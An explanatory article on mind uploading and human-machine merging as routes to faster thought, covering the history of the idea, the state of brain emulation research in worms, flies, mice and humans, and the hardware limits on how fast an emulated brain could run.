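# Mind uploading and human-machine merging as routes to faster thought

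## Where the idea of faster minds comes from

Mind uploading is the proposed copying of a person's brain into a computer, in enough detail that the computer would think much as the brain did. Human-machine merging is a less drastic proposal that would keep the living brain but connect it to computers so closely that the two work as one system. Nobody has yet uploaded a human being. Two reasons for wanting to are longer life and faster thought. The parts of a brain work slowly compared with those of a computer, so a mind running on a computer might do a year's thinking in a day, or conceivably in less than a minute.

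### Neurons, synapses and spikes

A neuron is a cell that specialises in signalling. It receives signals from other cells through fine branches. When the combined input is strong enough, the neuron fires, sending an electrical pulse called a spike down a longer fibre towards other neurons. A spike lasts about a thousandth of a second. When it reaches the junction with the next neuron, called a synapse, it usually releases a chemical that makes that neuron more or less likely to fire. Much of learning consists of changes in the strength of synapses. A human brain has tens of billions of neurons, many of them with thousands of synapses, and most neuroscientists think this signalling produces thought, memory and decisions.

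Neurons are slow by the standards of electronics. In *After Life*, an article adapted from his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1989) estimated that a neuron can switch under a thousand times a second, when computer components could already switch billions of times. The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, had expected computers to reach pulse speeds about a million times the brain's.

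Components a million times faster than neurons do not guarantee a mind a million times faster. Good noted that a brain's neurons all work at the same time, while the computers of his day did only a few things at once. He estimated that an artificial brain would cost a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars a neuron, which implies ten billion neurons. A single processor a million times faster than a neuron, updating them in turn, would take ten thousand times as long as the brain to update them all once. Good concluded that a machine would probably have to work in parallel too if it were to outdo human beings. He was not certain, because a brain built from unreliable cells may do far more operations than reliable parts would need.

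Mind uploading would be useless if minds could exist only in living tissue. Its proponents usually assume functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system's states work together, not on what it is made of. An abacus and a pocket calculator can do the same sum because beads and circuits pass through corresponding states, and a functionalist holds that neurons and some other hardware could have the same thought in much the same way. In *Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) reported "general agreement" at a 1992 workshop that minds can exist on nonbiological substrates. He added that the workshop's title, "How We Will Build a Machine That Thinks", had attracted few doubters, and he named the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle as respected critics of machine minds.

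The case for faster minds assumes functionalism without trying to prove it, but a weaker premise is enough for some purposes. In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) claims only that a good enough model of a brain would respond to inputs with the same sort of outputs as the original, and he leaves open whether it would feel anything. That premise is enough for asking how quickly the model would get through its work, but questions about what it would experience, or what anyone would owe it, require functionalism.

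### Clock time, subjective time and the speed-up factor

Clock time is time as an ordinary clock outside the mind measures it. Subjective time is the amount of a mind's own mental processing, stated as the time an ordinary human brain would need for it. The speed-up factor, s, is the ratio of the two:

s = subjective time ÷ clock time

A living brain has s = 1. A value below 1 describes a slower mind, and Vinge mentions the "farfetched possibility" of one, a human equivalent on weak hardware that was "literally slow". For values above 1, subjective time adds up quickly. The table shows how much passes in each stretch of clock time.

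| Speed-up factor s | One clock second | One clock hour | One clock day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | 10 hours | 10 days |
| 1,000 | 16 minutes 40 seconds | 41.7 days | 2.7 years |
| 1,000,000 | 11.6 days | 114 years | 2,738 years |

Early writers took their examples from across this range. Hanson imagined uploads at s = 260, living under an artificial sun that rises and sets about 260 times a day, so each of their days lasts five and a half of our minutes. Vinge asked readers to picture themselves as prisoners whose captors think a million times more slowly than they do. A year spent planning an escape would take about 32 seconds of the captors' time.

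Moravec preferred a factor of a thousand. He wrote that a month of events would then fill "a subjective span of a century", though a thousand months is about 83 years. He also supposed that a person at this speed could research the pros and cons of catching a dropped object while it fell, and perhaps solve its equations of motion. An object takes a little under half a second to fall one metre, or about seven and a half subjective minutes, which is enough time to solve the equations but not to do much research.

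All these figures measure processing. Whether a thousand subjective hours would also feel like a thousand hours is a separate question, about felt duration.

### Faster, better and more numerous

Discussions of superhuman minds often conflate thinking faster, thinking better and having more thinkers. A faster mind has the same thoughts as the original mind, but sooner. A better mind has thoughts that the original would not reach in any amount of time. More thinkers means more minds working at once, each of which may be ordinary.

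Suppose an engineering firm could run one engineer at s = 1,000 for an hour, or a thousand copies of her at normal speed for the same hour. Either way, the firm gets a thousand hours of thinking. If the job is to check a thousand unrelated drawings, both arrangements work equally well. If the job is a single design in which each decision depends on the one before, the fast engineer will be far along when the copies have barely begun. If the design requires an idea she is incapable of having, neither arrangement will produce it.

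Vinge distinguished faster minds from better ones. He called a human-equivalent mind run at a higher clock speed "weak superhumanity" and reserved "strong superhumanity" for something beyond that. He illustrated the difference with a dog's mind run very fast. Hanson treated speed and copying as separate properties of uploads and thought copying would have the more dramatic consequences.

The distinction is harder to maintain in practice than in theory. In Moravec's scenario, a mind sped up a thousandfold would be bored almost at once, so its owner delays the onset of boredom, then enlarges short-term memory to hold longer trains of thought, and then enlarges long-term memory. The result is a redesigned mind as well as a faster one, so an estimate of what speed alone can do has to leave out whatever the redesign contributes.

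### Two routes

One route to a faster mind is to replace the brain with a computer model. A whole brain emulation reproduces a brain's outputs by reproducing its internal causal processes at a chosen level of detail, and an upload is an emulation made from one particular person's brain. The idea appealed to Hanson because it would require little understanding of the brain. Programmers can move software to a new machine without knowing how it works, provided they know the language it was written in. By analogy, someone who knew how each small unit of a brain changes state and how the units connect could rebuild the brain without understanding its larger organisation. Hanson argued that such a model should exist, because ordinary physics is finite and local and because brain states survive small disturbances, but he acknowledged that it might be hard to find.

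The other route keeps the brain and joins it to machines, either loosely, as when a person works at a screen, or through a brain-computer interface, a device that reads signals from the brain, writes signals into it, or both. Vinge thought this was very likely the easier road to superhuman intelligence, because evolution has already solved the hardest development problems in human beings. Unlike an upload, which could in principle run faster in every part, a merged system still relies on neurons that work at their usual pace, so any gain in speed has to come from the work the machine takes over.

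Moravec designed his best-known thought experiment to suggest that an upload would be the same person as the original. A robot surgeon models a conscious patient's brain one thin layer at a time. Before the surgeon removes each layer, the patient can press a button to switch between the layer and its model, and should notice no difference. By the end, the skull is empty and the patient's thinking has never been interrupted. But Moravec adds that the finished program could run on two machines, giving two "thinking, feeling versions of you", and it is hard to say which of them the patient would have become. At s = 1,000, an upload that reasons as the engineer did gets through her kind of reasoning a thousand times sooner, whether or not it is the same person.

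### From Licklider to Kurzweil

The merging route has the older literature. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) hoped that brains and computers would soon be "coupled together very tightly" and would think as no human brain had. In 1957 he had recorded how he spent his working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He spent hours plotting graphs, for example, and then saw the relations immediately. His record covered only one person, as he admitted, but it gave a concrete reason to expect that a machine could speed up a person's thinking without altering the brain.

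Good added the idea of a feedback loop. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The loop depends on the quality of design, and Good did not include speed in his definition. He expected that, until the loop began, the best intellectual work would come from people and machines working very closely together.

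Moravec introduced the idea of an upload whose owner can turn up a control labelled "speed". He estimated from the work done by the retina that matching a whole brain would take ten trillion computer instructions a second. Based on the falling price of computing, he expected supercomputers to reach that level in a little over twenty years and personal computers in forty.

Vinge listed four ways in which science might produce greater-than-human intelligence:

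- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that "wake up" together with their users;
- interfaces so intimate that their users count as superhumanly intelligent;
- biological improvement of the human intellect itself.

The first three items on Vinge's list depend on better computer hardware. Merging is plainly on the list, as the third item, and uploading is not. Vinge's larger claim was that once greater-than-human intelligence drives progress, there seemed to be no reason why that progress would not include still more intelligent beings, "on a still-shorter time scale". He supported this with an analogy. Animals mostly adapt at the speed of natural selection, while people can try out possibilities in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such trials faster again would open a comparable gap. The analogy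 makes acceleration easy to imagine, but it doesn't show how long any one step would take or what might delay it. The idea of a speed explosion, in which fast minds design faster hardware for themselves at ever shorter intervals, has the same limitation.

Hanson brought in economics by asking what would follow if uploads arrived before anyone could program human-level intelligence from scratch. He argued that cheap copying would make the upload population grow very fast and push wages down, even as total wealth rose. In his scenario, speed is one variable among several, and how much speed an upload buys depends partly on the price of hardware.

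The inventor Ray Kurzweil did the most to generalise from the hardware trend. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) begins by complaining that people have always expected the future to resemble their present. According to Fortune, he predicts that by about 2045 technology will be advancing too rapidly for "strictly biological" humans to comprehend, because every field is turning into information technology and will improve at the same rate. On Moravec's price curve, computing per dollar doubled at a steady rate, about every two years. In a Scientific American plot of 49 calculating machines, the doubling time shrinks from three years before 1950 to two years and then to one near the end of the century. Both curves measure computing per dollar rather than s. Cheaper computing can be used as readily to run more minds as to run faster ones, and it speeds up a single mind only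 if the additional hardware can work on the same train of thought.

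## What emulating a brain requires, and how far the work has come

Speeding up a copied brain first requires a working copy, and nobody has yet built one for any animal. Neuroscientists have complete wiring maps for a worm and a fly, computer models that reproduce some of what those animals do, and detailed maps of tiny samples of mouse and human brain.

### Simulation and emulation

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) takes its definitions from a 2008 roadmap by the Oxford researchers Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. A simulation, unlike an emulation, can match a brain's outputs without reproducing the processes behind them.

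A language model trained on someone's diary differs from an emulation of her brain. The model may write convincingly in her style and repeat her opinions, but if a user asks about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent one. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. The diary holds far too little information to determine what she remembers, because many different brains could have written the same pages.

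Hanson assumes only that a good enough model of a brain would respond to inputs as the original did. A simulation trained on past outputs would probably fail to meet this standard, because an upload would have to respond correctly in situations that nobody has recorded.

### From a living brain to a running model

The work has three steps: recording a brain's activity, mapping its wiring, and building a model from both.

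Modellers need recordings of neural activity to set a model's parameters and to check its predictions. Ordinary brain scans cannot pick out single neurons. Electrodes can time individual spikes to the millisecond, but only for a few thousand neurons at once. Calcium imaging, which uses a protein that glows when a neuron is active, has covered about a million neurons in a mouse's cortex, but at two images a second, which is too slow to separate one spike from the next. Sensors that respond to voltage are fast enough, and one team has used them on 25,000 to 33,000 neurons in a single young zebrafish. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, nobody has yet captured every spike from more than 90 per cent of an animal's neurons at once. Recording alone shows only correlations, but researchers can test what causes what by using light to switch chosen neurons on or off.

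Current mapping methods destroy the brain. Technicians preserve the dead tissue chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph the slices with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect and through how many synapses. Tracing a fly neuron took about 11 hours of human work in a 2018 project, and the later FlyWire project cut this to 19 minutes. A newer method, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue in a gel until a light microscope can pick out the synapses. Moravec's imagined patient stayed conscious throughout his operation, but no existing method can map a living brain in this detail.

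To build the model, researchers give every neuron a rule for changing state. In the simplest common rule for neurons that spike, "leaky integrate-and-fire", input raises the neuron's voltage, which leaks away over time. If the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and resets. More detailed models divide each neuron into compartments and calculate the currents through its membrane. Researchers then compare the model's activity with recordings they didn't use to build it, and connect the model to a simulated or robotic body so that what it does affects what it senses next.

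### The criteria for a minimal emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues use the term "minimal brain emulation" for a model that meets only the minimum requirements for an emulation. They rate a model's internals on seven properties, each with its own scale.

| Property | Least detailed | Partway | Most detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiring | Artificial | Statistical rules, partly from real maps | Complete, verified connectome |
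| Neurons included | Small circuit | Roughly the whole brain | Roughly the whole body |
| Cell types | One | Some subclasses | Diverse, perhaps including cells other than neurons |
| Plasticity | None | Synapse strengths change with activity | Connections also grow and disappear |
| Neuron model | Units without spikes | Single points that spike | Several compartments per neuron |
| Neuromodulation | None | Several chemical systems | Interacting systems with feedback |
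| Timing | None, or very coarse | Fine enough for spikes | Microseconds or faster |

Plasticity is the brain's ability to change its connections, and neuromodulators are chemicals such as dopamine that alter how whole circuits respond. A model counts as "whole brain" if it includes at least 90 per cent of the animal's neurons. Separate scales cover the model's behaviour, including how it copes with unfamiliar situations and whether it can learn over seconds, days or years. A model that meets the minimum is only a candidate, and researchers still have to measure how accurately it matches the animal.

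Max Schons, who led the project, gives a shorter list in *Building Brains on a Computer*, a 2026 essay published by Asimov Press. He would require a wiring diagram, accurate neural activity, plasticity, and some non-neuronal cells and modulatory systems such as hormones. He writes that no existing model has all of them.

The gap in plasticity matters most for faster thought. A model with fixed connections might recognise a face or finish a movement, but it could not form lasting memories. An engineer emulated this way at s = 1,000 would keep losing her earlier conclusions, so she would not get a thousand hours of design work done in an hour.

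### Why a wiring map is not enough

The worm *C. elegans* has only about 300 neurons. Biologists published its connectome in 1986, but nobody has yet emulated its nervous system. One reason is that electron microscopes show the shape of a synapse but little of its chemistry. Modellers often have to infer which chemical a neuron releases, and they cannot see which receptors detect it or which channels carry current through the membrane. All of these affect how strongly one neuron influences another.

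Signals also travel between neurons outside the wiring. In an experiment that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the worm's head one after another while imaging the rest. They measured signalling between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The results often differed from the connectome's predictions, partly because neurons release signalling molecules that act beyond the synapse. The worm has more than 300 neuropeptides, one family of such molecules, and the 2025 survey found no worm model that included them.

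A wiring map also leaves out the animal's present state. Hungry flies often choose cooler places than fed ones, though a fly's connectome is essentially the same before and after a meal. Recording more activity helps only up to a point, because many different settings of a model can reproduce the same recordings. The paper therefore calls for more experiments in which researchers disturb chosen neurons.

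Hanson's comparison between uploading a brain and moving software to a new machine still holds, but neuroscientists so far understand only part of how the brain's software works. They know how a worm's neurons connect, but much less about how each neuron changes state.

### Progress by animal

The figures below come mainly from the 2025 survey and describe the field as of September that year.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Large recordings | Models |
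|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | About 300 | Complete, from several animals | About 150 neurons | 136 neurons with a simulated body |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, corrections unfinished | Over 70,000 neurons, about once a second | Separate circuits and behaviours |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Complete | Most of the brain, but not every cell separately | Nearly the whole brain |
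| Mouse | About 70 million | A cubic millimetre of cortex | Up to a million neurons | Parts of the cortex |
| Human | About 86 billion | About a cubic millimetre of cortex | Tiny samples from patients | Full neuron count, with guessed wiring |

The most detailed worm model, BAAIWorm, includes 14 types of membrane channel and a body with 96 muscles. The only behaviour it reproduces is crawling in a realistic zigzag towards an attractive chemical. Simeon and colleagues instead trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, which makes their model a simulation in the sense used here. It predicted the worms' neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. They estimate that extending this to roughly two minutes would take recordings from about 8,400 worms.

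Modellers badly lack activity and wiring data from the same animal, and the zebrafish may soon provide both. One team recorded more than 70,000 neurons in a fish for two hours, then imaged its whole brain at the resolution needed to trace synapses. In September 2025 the survey projected that this fish's connectome would be ready within about a year.

The fruit fly has the most complete map of any animal with a brain this large. FlyWire's connectome, from an adult female, contains more than 50 million synapses and took 33 person-years of human correction. Philip Shiu and colleagues used it in 2024 to model about 127,400 neurons, all of them leaky integrate-and-fire units. They set the strength of each connection with one formula:

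strength = (+1 or −1) × number of synapses × W

The sign depends on whether the first neuron excites or inhibits the second, which the team inferred from software predictions of the first neuron's chemical messenger. W is the same for every synapse in the brain and was the only number they had to fit. They chose it so that strong stimulation of the sugar-sensing neurons made a particular motor neuron fire at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate. That motor neuron extends the fly's proboscis, its feeding tube.

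The team then tested the model on feeding and antenna cleaning, using recordings and experiments in which they switched neurons on or off in living flies. It was right on 91 per cent of 164 predictions. One new finding was that a little-understood group of taste neurons inhibits feeding. The modellers fitted only one number, so they could hardly have tuned the model to produce these results. Much of the information about these two circuits must therefore lie in the wiring. But both circuits are short, well-studied routes from sensation to movement. The model has no neuromodulation beyond simple excitation and inhibition, and its neurons stay silent until something stimulates them, so researchers can learn little from it about memory or decisions.

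A consortium recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in a mouse's visual cortex, then mapped a cubic millimetre of the same tissue, about 0.2 per cent of the mouse's brain. The map contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The human sample, from the temporal cortex, is slightly less than a millionth of a human brain. It contains about 16,000 neurons, and people had fully checked 104 of them.

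A 2024 project at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has. According to Schons's essay for Asimov Press, the researchers extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan and gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, perhaps a fifth to a tenth of the real number. The project showed that a supercomputer can simulate that many simple neurons, though much more slowly than a living brain works. Without real wiring, the simulation could not have copied anyone's mind.

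### The Eon Systems fly

In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean dust from its antennae and then eats. The company said it had connected a complete emulation of a fly's brain to a virtual body, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, told The Verge that "this is, in our view, a real uploaded animal".

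Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more cautious and describes a combination of published parts. The brain is the Shiu model. Shiu, who also co-wrote the 2025 survey, was on Eon's team. A second published model handles motion vision. The body has 87 joints and comes from an X-ray scan of a real fly. Every 15 milliseconds, the software passes sensory events to the brain model, reads the activity of a few output neurons and moves the body accordingly.

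The wiring and the body's shape therefore come from real flies, but the links between brain and body do not. In a living fly, more than 1,000 descending neurons carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord. Eon used only a handful of output neurons. Two types steer, another sets the forward speed, and a motor neuron triggers feeding. The team set by hand how strongly a stimulus excites the sensory neurons and how sharply the output neurons turn the body. Software trained to imitate walking flies then moves the legs. Eon calls the visual activity "decorative" because it barely affects what the simulated fly does, and acknowledges that learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing.

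Some of the sharpest criticism came from the Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes brain emulation. In *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, the foundation argues that a body already programmed to walk and groom can hide a brain model's mistakes. It claims that even random signals could look like fly behaviour after passing through such a body.

Two weeks after Eon's announcement, other researchers demonstrated something close to that scenario. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* describes their preprint, in which a neural network based on a worm's connectome operates a virtual fly's body. If a worm's wiring can make a virtual fly walk, then walking is poor evidence that the fly's own wiring produces the movement. Eon has stronger evidence for how its fly starts to groom or feed, because Shiu's team had checked those circuits against living flies.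 But they did so before the model had a body, so the video adds little to that evidence.

The missing nerve cord is another problem. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* reports that it was among the first things neuroscientists asked about. The omission looks more serious in light of a map of the fly's entire nervous system, published in Nature in June 2026. According to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals*, many local circuits share the control of behaviour, so a model without the nerve cord is missing part of the controller.

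Eon's fly does not count as an upload either. The Carboncopies Foundation calls a model generic if it does not carry an individual's memories or synapse strengths. FlyWire's wiring did come from one fly, but the model uses the same value of W for every synapse, so it cannot preserve whatever that fly had stored in the strengths of individual synapses.

Similar claims returned in September 2026, after the release of a map of the male fly's central nervous system. The map covers more than 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. Hobbyists soon had virtual flies playing video games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) found that most of the demonstrations with available code lacked a full loop from sensation to movement. The fly playing Beat Saber, a rhythm game, had been overtrained on one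 track and could not play others.

### Dates and prices

When Sandberg and Bostrom wrote their roadmap in 2008, whole brain emulation was largely theoretical. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that researchers can now record about a hundred times as much data from neurons each second as they could then. The cost of mapping has fallen too, from about $16,500 a neuron for the original worm connectome to about $100 for recent zebrafish work.

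Forecasts of the time and money needed to map a mouse brain have fallen quickly. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that a mouse connectome could take up to 17 years, with imaging costing $200 million to $300 million and human correction a further $7 billion to $21 billion. Schons now thinks $100 million and about five years would be enough. He cites expansion microscopy, protein labels that give each neuron its own colour, and PATHFINDER, a Google tool that can check about 67,200 cubic microns of tissue an hour. At that rate, one system would need more than six million hours to check a mouse brain, and about 150 systems running day and night would need five years.

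His price is about $1.40 per neuron, some seventy times cheaper than the recent zebrafish work. At that rate, a human connectome would cost about $120 billion. Scaling by volume instead gives a figure closer to $300 billion, because a human brain is roughly 3,000 times the size of a mouse's. Mapping a human brain would therefore require costs to fall much further, even if the mouse project met its budget.

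The Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, reported in May 2026 that scientists expect full emulations of the zebrafish and fruit fly in three to eight years, and of a human in a few decades. Schons also expects a human emulation "likely in the next few decades", within his readers' lifetimes. The two forecasts are not independent, because the institute was describing a report that Schons led and that one of its own researchers, Anton Arkhipov, co-wrote.

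Both forecasts are also better supported for mapping than for the rest of the work. Mapping has a record of falling prices, and dead tissue can be stored while microscopes improve. There is no comparable record for inferring how neurons behave from their appearance. A human emulation would depend on such inference, since Zanichelli and colleagues expect recordings from single neurons to cover only a small part of any mammal's brain for the foreseeable future. They also estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

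### Whether AI comes first

In Hanson's scenario, uploads came before human-level AI. Today the opposite order looks more likely. If a human emulation is a few decades away, anyone who expects human-level AI within twenty years should expect the AI to come first.

Capable AI would then speed up some parts of the work on emulation more than others. It could take over tracing neurons and correcting the traces almost at once, and it might design better experiments. But laboratories would still have to preserve, slice, stain and image the tissue. They would probably want to test the whole process on mice before risking a person's brain, and to confirm that an emulation learns normally over months, they would have to run it through months of experience. A year or more might pass between the arrival of such AI and the first human upload, even with generous funding.

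One objection to the forecasts for emulation is that they assume a small field with modest budgets. Money on the scale now going into AI could bring the date forward, at least for the parts of the work that depend on more microscopes and staff. It would help less with discovering the rules by which synapses change over hours and days, because the imaging methods that show a synapse clearly also destroy it, so researchers cannot watch the same one change.

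Uploads could also come first if progress in AI stalled, or if governments halted it for long enough. But emulation would then lose some of the help it gets from AI, since much of its recent fall in cost is due to AI that traces neurons. Uploads would have their best chance of coming first if a pause stopped only the most powerful systems and left tools like PATHFINDER in use.

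## How fast an emulated brain could run

Actual brain simulations are nowhere near the millionfold speed-up over a living person's thinking that admirers of mind uploading often say is possible. One supercomputer model with as many neurons as a human brain needs at least 65 seconds to simulate one second of brain activity. The millionfold figure rests on the kind of comparison Good made between neurons and computer components. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a processor completes a few billion cycles. The fastest nerve fibres carry spikes at about 100 metres a second, and light, which sets the limit for electronic signals, travels three million times faster.

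### From processor cycles to neural events

A processor cycle is a much smaller event than the firing of a neuron. In one cycle, a processor might add two numbers. To reproduce one firing, it has to add up signals from many synapses, recalculate the neuron's voltage again and again as they arrive, check it against the threshold and pass on the spike. A fair comparison divides by the number of cycles all this takes:

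s = processor cycles per second ÷ (firings per second × cycles per firing)

A processor that runs at 4 billion cycles a second completes 20 million cycles for each firing of a neuron that fires 200 times a second. The speedup, s, would be 20 million if emulating each firing took one cycle, or 2,000 if it took 10,000 cycles.

Hanson allowed for this by assuming 10,000 cycles per firing, but he still arrived at a speed-up of a million because he used the fastest known circuits instead of ordinary processors. For a neuron that fires 100 times a second, that speed-up requires a trillion cycles a second. Individual transistors in laboratories have come close to that rate. Complete processors have stayed at a few billion cycles a second for about twenty years, mainly because faster switching produces more heat than engineers can remove. Hanson was therefore estimating what specialised hardware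 might one day do, assuming there is enough of it to work on every neuron at once.

### The time available for each update

Most computer models of brains update all their neurons together in small, fixed time steps. A common step is 0.1 milliseconds of brain time, the time that passes in the modelled brain. Rhodes, Peres and colleagues (2019), in *Real-Time Cortical Simulation on Neuromorphic Hardware*, chose this step to get the timing of spikes right. Longer steps need less computing but are less accurate. Lu, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, used one-millisecond steps for Fudan University's model of 86 billion neurons. Over one second of brain time, the voltages were off by about 5 per cent compared with those from steps a thousand times shorter, and the error tended to grow in longer runs.

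The faster an emulation runs, the less clock time it has for each step.

| s | Clock time per 0.1 ms step | Cycles of a 4-billion-cycle processor | Distance light travels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 microseconds | 400,000 | 30 km |
| 1,000 | 100 nanoseconds | 400 | 30 m |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 nanoseconds | 0.4 | 3 cm |

Within each step, the computer has to recalculate the voltages, collect the new spikes, send them to other processors and add their effects to the receiving neurons. At s = 1,000 it would have 100 nanoseconds for all of this, and fetching a single item from main memory can take that long. At s = 1,000,000 it would have 0.1 nanoseconds, which is too short for an ordinary processor to finish one cycle. Light would travel only 3 centimetres in that time, so no machine the size of a human brain could send a signal from one side to the other within a step.

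Not every signal has to arrive by the next step. A spike might take 5 milliseconds to cross a living brain, so an emulation running at s = 1,000 would have 5 microseconds to deliver it. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) report in *CerebroSim* that a message takes 1.07 microseconds to cross one network link in LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. A message could therefore cross four such links in the time available. Their software uses the delay by sending spikes early and holding each one until it is due. At s = 1,000,000, the spike would have to arrive within 5 nanoseconds, and crossing even one link would take about two hundred times too long.

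A spike can pass between neighbouring neurons in as little as 0.1 milliseconds, which leaves much less time for communication. If two neighbours were on different computers in a network like LineShine's, having to send one message per step would limit s to about 93. A faster emulation would have to keep closely connected neurons on the same chip.

### Why adding processors stops helping

An emulation can divide a brain's neurons among many processors. Adding processors works well for modelling a larger brain at the same speed, but less well for speeding up a brain of fixed size, because each processor then has fewer neurons to calculate and more messages to exchange relative to its calculations.

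Feng's team simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on up to 18,432 of LineShine's nodes, each of which is in effect a computer with 608 cores. Increasing the number of nodes from 4,608 to 18,432 made the model run about 3.8 times faster, close to the ideal of four. A model half the size sped up almost as much when its nodes increased from 2,304 to 9,216. But doubling its nodes again, to 18,432, made it only about 1.5 times faster, because the nodes could no longer finish sending spikes while they were calculating.

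Memory access also limits speed. Simulating a simple neuron takes very little arithmetic, but the processor has to fetch data for the synapses that a spike activates from locations scattered through the computer's memory. In Feng's largest run, the nodes achieved about 1 per cent of their theoretical peak for arithmetic.

Kurth, Senk and colleagues (2021), in *Sub-realtime simulation of a neuronal network of natural density*, saw the same problem on a single server. In one arrangement, their simulation sped up as they added cores, but slowed suddenly when they added the 33rd, the first core that had to share a cache (a small store of fast memory) with another.

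A rough calculation shows that memory speed can limit an emulation much more than processing speed does. If neurons fire once a second on average and a computer needs 8 bytes to describe each synapse, it would have to read 800 trillion bytes to simulate one second of activity in a brain with 100 trillion synapses. The fastest memory in LineShine's 18,432 nodes can deliver about 150 quadrillion bytes a second, enough for s = 180 or so if no read is wasted. If each synapse needed ten arithmetic operations per spike, the processors in the same nodes could in theory reach s = 2,200. Zanichelli and colleagues likewise conclude that memory capacity and the connections between chips now limit simulations of mammalian brains more than processing power does.

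Feng's team also tested a memory-saving method that an upload could not use. The computer recreates each synapse from a random-number formula whenever a spike reaches it, rather than storing it. This and a more compact index cut memory use to about 22 per cent of the usual amount in a test on 144 nodes. The method works because the model's detailed wiring is random. An upload's synapses would hold what a particular person had learned, so the computer would have to store them all.

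### Event-driven and analogue hardware

SpiNNaker, a machine built at the University of Manchester, was designed specifically for spiking neurons. It sends each spike as a small packet through its own routers, and its processors handle the packets as they arrive. Rhodes and colleagues tested it on the field's standard benchmark, a model of the circuit beneath a square millimetre of cortex, with about 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses. Only about 25 neurons fire in a typical time step, so event-driven hardware can ignore nearly all the connections, although it must still handle bursts of around 90 neurons firing in a step.

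An earlier version of the model ran on SpiNNaker 20 times slower than real time. In 2019, Rhodes's team reached real time by giving different jobs to different groups of processors, and kept it up for 12 hours. SpiNNaker still updates its neurons' voltages on a regular timer, so although event-driven messaging reduces the work in each step, every step has to finish on time.

Another approach is to put memory right beside each processor. In October 2026, Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues reported in *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* that they had run the same circuit at a record 22.7 times real time. They used four IPUs, chips that Graphcore designed for AI, in which every core has its own fast memory. Each core looked up only the synapses it stored itself. With eight chips, the speed fell to 15.6 times real time. The circuit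 needs so little arithmetic that the additional processors apparently saved less time than the extra communication took.

Analogue chips model neurons with physical circuits instead of calculating their voltages step by step. BrainScaleS-2, developed at Heidelberg University, contains small electrical circuits whose voltages rise, leak away and reset much as a neuron's does. The designers chose components that make these changes about a thousand times faster than a neuron does.

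In exchange for this speed, BrainScaleS-2 needs many chips and is less flexible than an ordinary computer. Each chip has 512 neuron circuits with 256 synapses each, and Schöfmann's team calculates that the benchmark circuit would need over 2,000 chips. At the same density, 100 trillion synapses would need about 760 million. Spikes would also pass between chips a thousand times as often as they do between the corresponding parts of a living brain, so communication would again become a problem. If an emulation turned out to need a more complicated kind of neuron, engineers might have to design a new chip, while an ordinary computer would only need new software.

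### Measured speeds

The largest models vary in detail as well as size. In November 2025 the Allen Institute and its Japanese partners announced a simulation of a mouse's cortex on Fugaku, one of the world's fastest supercomputers. The model divides each neuron into many compartments to show how electrical activity spreads along the cell's branches. The announcement did not include the simulation's speed.

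In *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) modelled patches from 32 areas of a macaque monkey's visual cortex using GPUs, chips that do many calculations at once. They also estimate that the JUPITER supercomputer at Germany's Jülich Research Centre could hold a network of 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, roughly the size of a human cortex. This is an estimate of what would fit in memory, not of how fast the network would run.

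The last column of the table gives brain time divided by clock time, which is what s would be if these models had minds.

| Model | Neurons | Synapses | Detail and hardware | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain, Lu and colleagues | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Simple neurons, 14,012 GPUs | 0.008 to 0.015 |
| Human brain, Feng and colleagues | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Simple neurons, 18,432 nodes | Not reported |
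| Mouse cortex, Allen Institute and partners | Almost 10 million | 26 billion | Neurons with many compartments, Fugaku | Not announced |
| Macaque visual areas, Golosio and colleagues | 4.13 million | 24.2 billion | Simple neurons, 32 GPUs | About 0.07 |
| Benchmark circuit, Schöfmann and colleagues | 77,000 | 300 million | Simple neurons, 4 IPUs | 22.7 |
| BrainScaleS-2, one chip | 512 | 131,072 | Analogue neurons | About 1,000 |

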